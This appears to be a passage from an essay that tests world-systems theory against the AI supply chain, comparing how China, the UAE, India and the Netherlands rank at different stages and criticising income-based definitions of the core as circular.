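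The AI supply chain only partly fits this account. In several of Fernández's comparisons, Sino-Asia includes Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but American export controls limit what Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers can sell to China. The contrast between American finance and Asian production is also less clear now that American technology companies are investing heavily in data centres, though Fernández could reply that Asian factories make much of the equipment for them.

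Moretti, Sidler and Fernández had called China a "semi-peripheral challenger" in a 2024 article, so Fernández evidently sees no conflict between a middle rank and fast growth. There is no conflict, because a country can at the same time give up more labour than it receives, have the world's second-largest military budget and grow faster than any other large economy. Evidence for one of these labels is therefore seldom evidence against another.

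### One country, several ranks

In AI a country's rank varies from stage to stage, as four cases show.

| Country | Chips | Computing power | Models | Data labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Designs and makes its own, years behind and at low margins | About 10% of the world total | Close to the frontier, often free to download | Mostly at home, in poorer provinces |
| United Arab Emirates | Imports them under American licence | Modest so far, with very large plans | Open-weight models behind the frontier | Little |
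| India | Many designers, mostly for foreign firms; first large factory still to come | Largely foreign-owned | Mainly a customer | A major supplier |
| Netherlands | The only maker of the best lithography machines | Hosts mostly foreign companies' machines | No frontier developer | Mainly a buyer |

By income, the Netherlands and the Emirates belong to the core, China to the semi-periphery, and India to the semi-periphery or just below it. Their places in the AI supply chain follow this order only loosely. The Dutch position depends on a single company. The Emirates are using their oil income to buy a place in a new industry. The four oil exporters that fell out of Babones's core would probably have benefited from a similar investment.

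Even the state newspaper China Daily, in a June 2026 article about China's rise, credits the United States with dominance in finance, advanced technology and military alliances, and claims only manufacturing, logistics and infrastructure for China. The article ranks the two countries by activity, which is how Arrighi and Drangel defined the core.

Companies and workers within one country differ just as much. Taiwan has both TSMC and the much less profitable ASE, and India has both engineers who design chips for American firms and workers like Sunita Rathore. People at both ends count equally towards their country's average.

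Taylor, a geographer, tested in 1988 whether the clusters were merely a product of national borders by replacing countries with cells of equal population. Grell-Brisk and Chase-Dunn report that Taylor found much the same zones and gaps. Because Taylor used the same national income figures as Arrighi and Drangel, the test could show that the clusters did not depend on countries' different sizes, but it could not rule out that income differences within countries mattered. Babones left China out when he drew his boundaries because its population is so large. A map of incomes by province might put Beijing in or near the core and Gansu well below it.

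Still, the country is a useful unit of analysis for some purposes. Wages for similar work differ far more between countries than within them, largely because workers cannot cross borders freely. Also, only governments can impose export controls and taxes.

Profits are tied less closely to countries than wages are. They concentrate at particular stages of the supply chain and in particular firms, and they leave the country when shareholders live abroad, as most of TSMC's do. Ranking countries therefore helps explain who gets low wages in the AI industry, but it is much less useful for explaining who gets the profits.

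### A definition that fits every case

The definition by activities is consistent with all of this, since it allows every country a mix of activities. But it fits every possible mix, so it doesn't predict which one a country will have.

The argument also becomes circular when theorists use income as the evidence. They identify core activities by the large surplus these bring in, infer a country's share of them from its income, and then explain its income by that share. Arrighi and Drangel avoided part of this problem by predicting the number of clusters, which a country's own income cannot guarantee. But their method still cannot show that Denmark is rich because of its activities, since it measures those activities only by Denmark's income.

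Arrighi and Drangel had made a similar complaint about Wallerstein's 1979 list of semi-peripheral countries. It seemed to include any state with middling income or middling power, and they thought Wallerstein could have written it without the concept of a semi-periphery. Babones's figures support this. Nine countries on the list, including Canada, Australia, Italy and Norway, were in the core every year from 1975 to 2002. Five others, including India, China, Nigeria and Zaire, were in the periphery throughout. Only five (Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey) were consistently semi-peripheral, and Wallerstein had marked Chile as doubtful.

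Norway's rise poses another problem for the theory. Grell-Brisk and Chase-Dunn cite research by Samuel Cohn and colleagues, who attribute it to fishing grounds and canning, a technology cheap enough for middle-class owners. Cohn calls this "un-exploitative development". If a country can reach the core this way, being in the core is not by itself evidence of exploitation.

The new labels for China run the same risk as Wallerstein's list. When a country fits none of the three zones, calling it "semi-core" or "quasi-centre" describes it better but explains nothing, unless the author also says what would move a country out of the new category. Karatasli's revision has a related weakness, because few sets of clusters could contradict it. Wallerstein's claim of three permanent zones could be refuted, and Karatasli's income data count against it. Karatasli instead proposes that the number of clusters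 may change in any great crisis, and says that nobody can know in advance how.

But Karatasli does make one forecast, that most of the world's people will not reach core incomes and merge into a single cluster. China's entry into the core would not refute this by itself, but it would enlarge the core, whose size has long been constant. If India entered as well, that would largely refute the forecast.

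The definition by activities could also produce testable claims if theorists identified core activities before looking at profits. They could count the firms able to perform a stage of the supply chain and estimate how long a newcomer would need to join them. High-bandwidth memory would have qualified as a core activity by both measures in 2022, but its main producer lost money the following year. Extreme ultraviolet lithography would also have qualified, and ASML has stayed very profitable. Comparing enough stages would show how often barriers to entry lead to profits, a link the theory currently treats as true by definition.

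### Decades of statistics, four years of AI

Babones called a move lasting only after five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by his standard it is too early to say that any country has changed its place in the present AI industry. Arrighi's results suggest waiting even longer, since many moves lasted ten or twenty years and then reversed.

Most of the changes would barely affect national incomes. The imaginary data centre in Johor would pay Malaysia at most about $190 million a year in wages, electricity bills and tax, less than a twentieth of one per cent of the country's output. Malaysia would need dozens of such centres to raise its income by even 2 per cent. A country could therefore gain or lose an important role in AI for years without changing position on Arrighi and Drangel's chart.

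Countries' positions also change faster in some stages of the chain than in others. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model within weeks, whereas South Korea took 28 years to go from Japanese subcontracts to the lead in memory chips. China's strength in models could therefore be an early sign of further gains, or other countries could soon match it, while its weakness in lithography will probably last for years. A single average rank would hide this difference.

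Moving into a new stage of production may not raise a country's income. Arrighi found that middle-income countries had been catching up with rich countries in industrialisation since the 1960s, but that the income gap widened sharply in the 1980s. Once many countries could make steel or shirts, making them brought in less. SMIC's thin margins look like the same effect in chips. China as a whole is the main exception, because manufacturing has raised its relative income many times over since 1990.

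Malaysia stayed in the semi-periphery in every year of Babones's data, while South Korea moved up a zone in 1976 and again in 1992. Both countries had American chip assembly plants by the early 1970s, so it would not have been possible to predict from the plants which country would rise.
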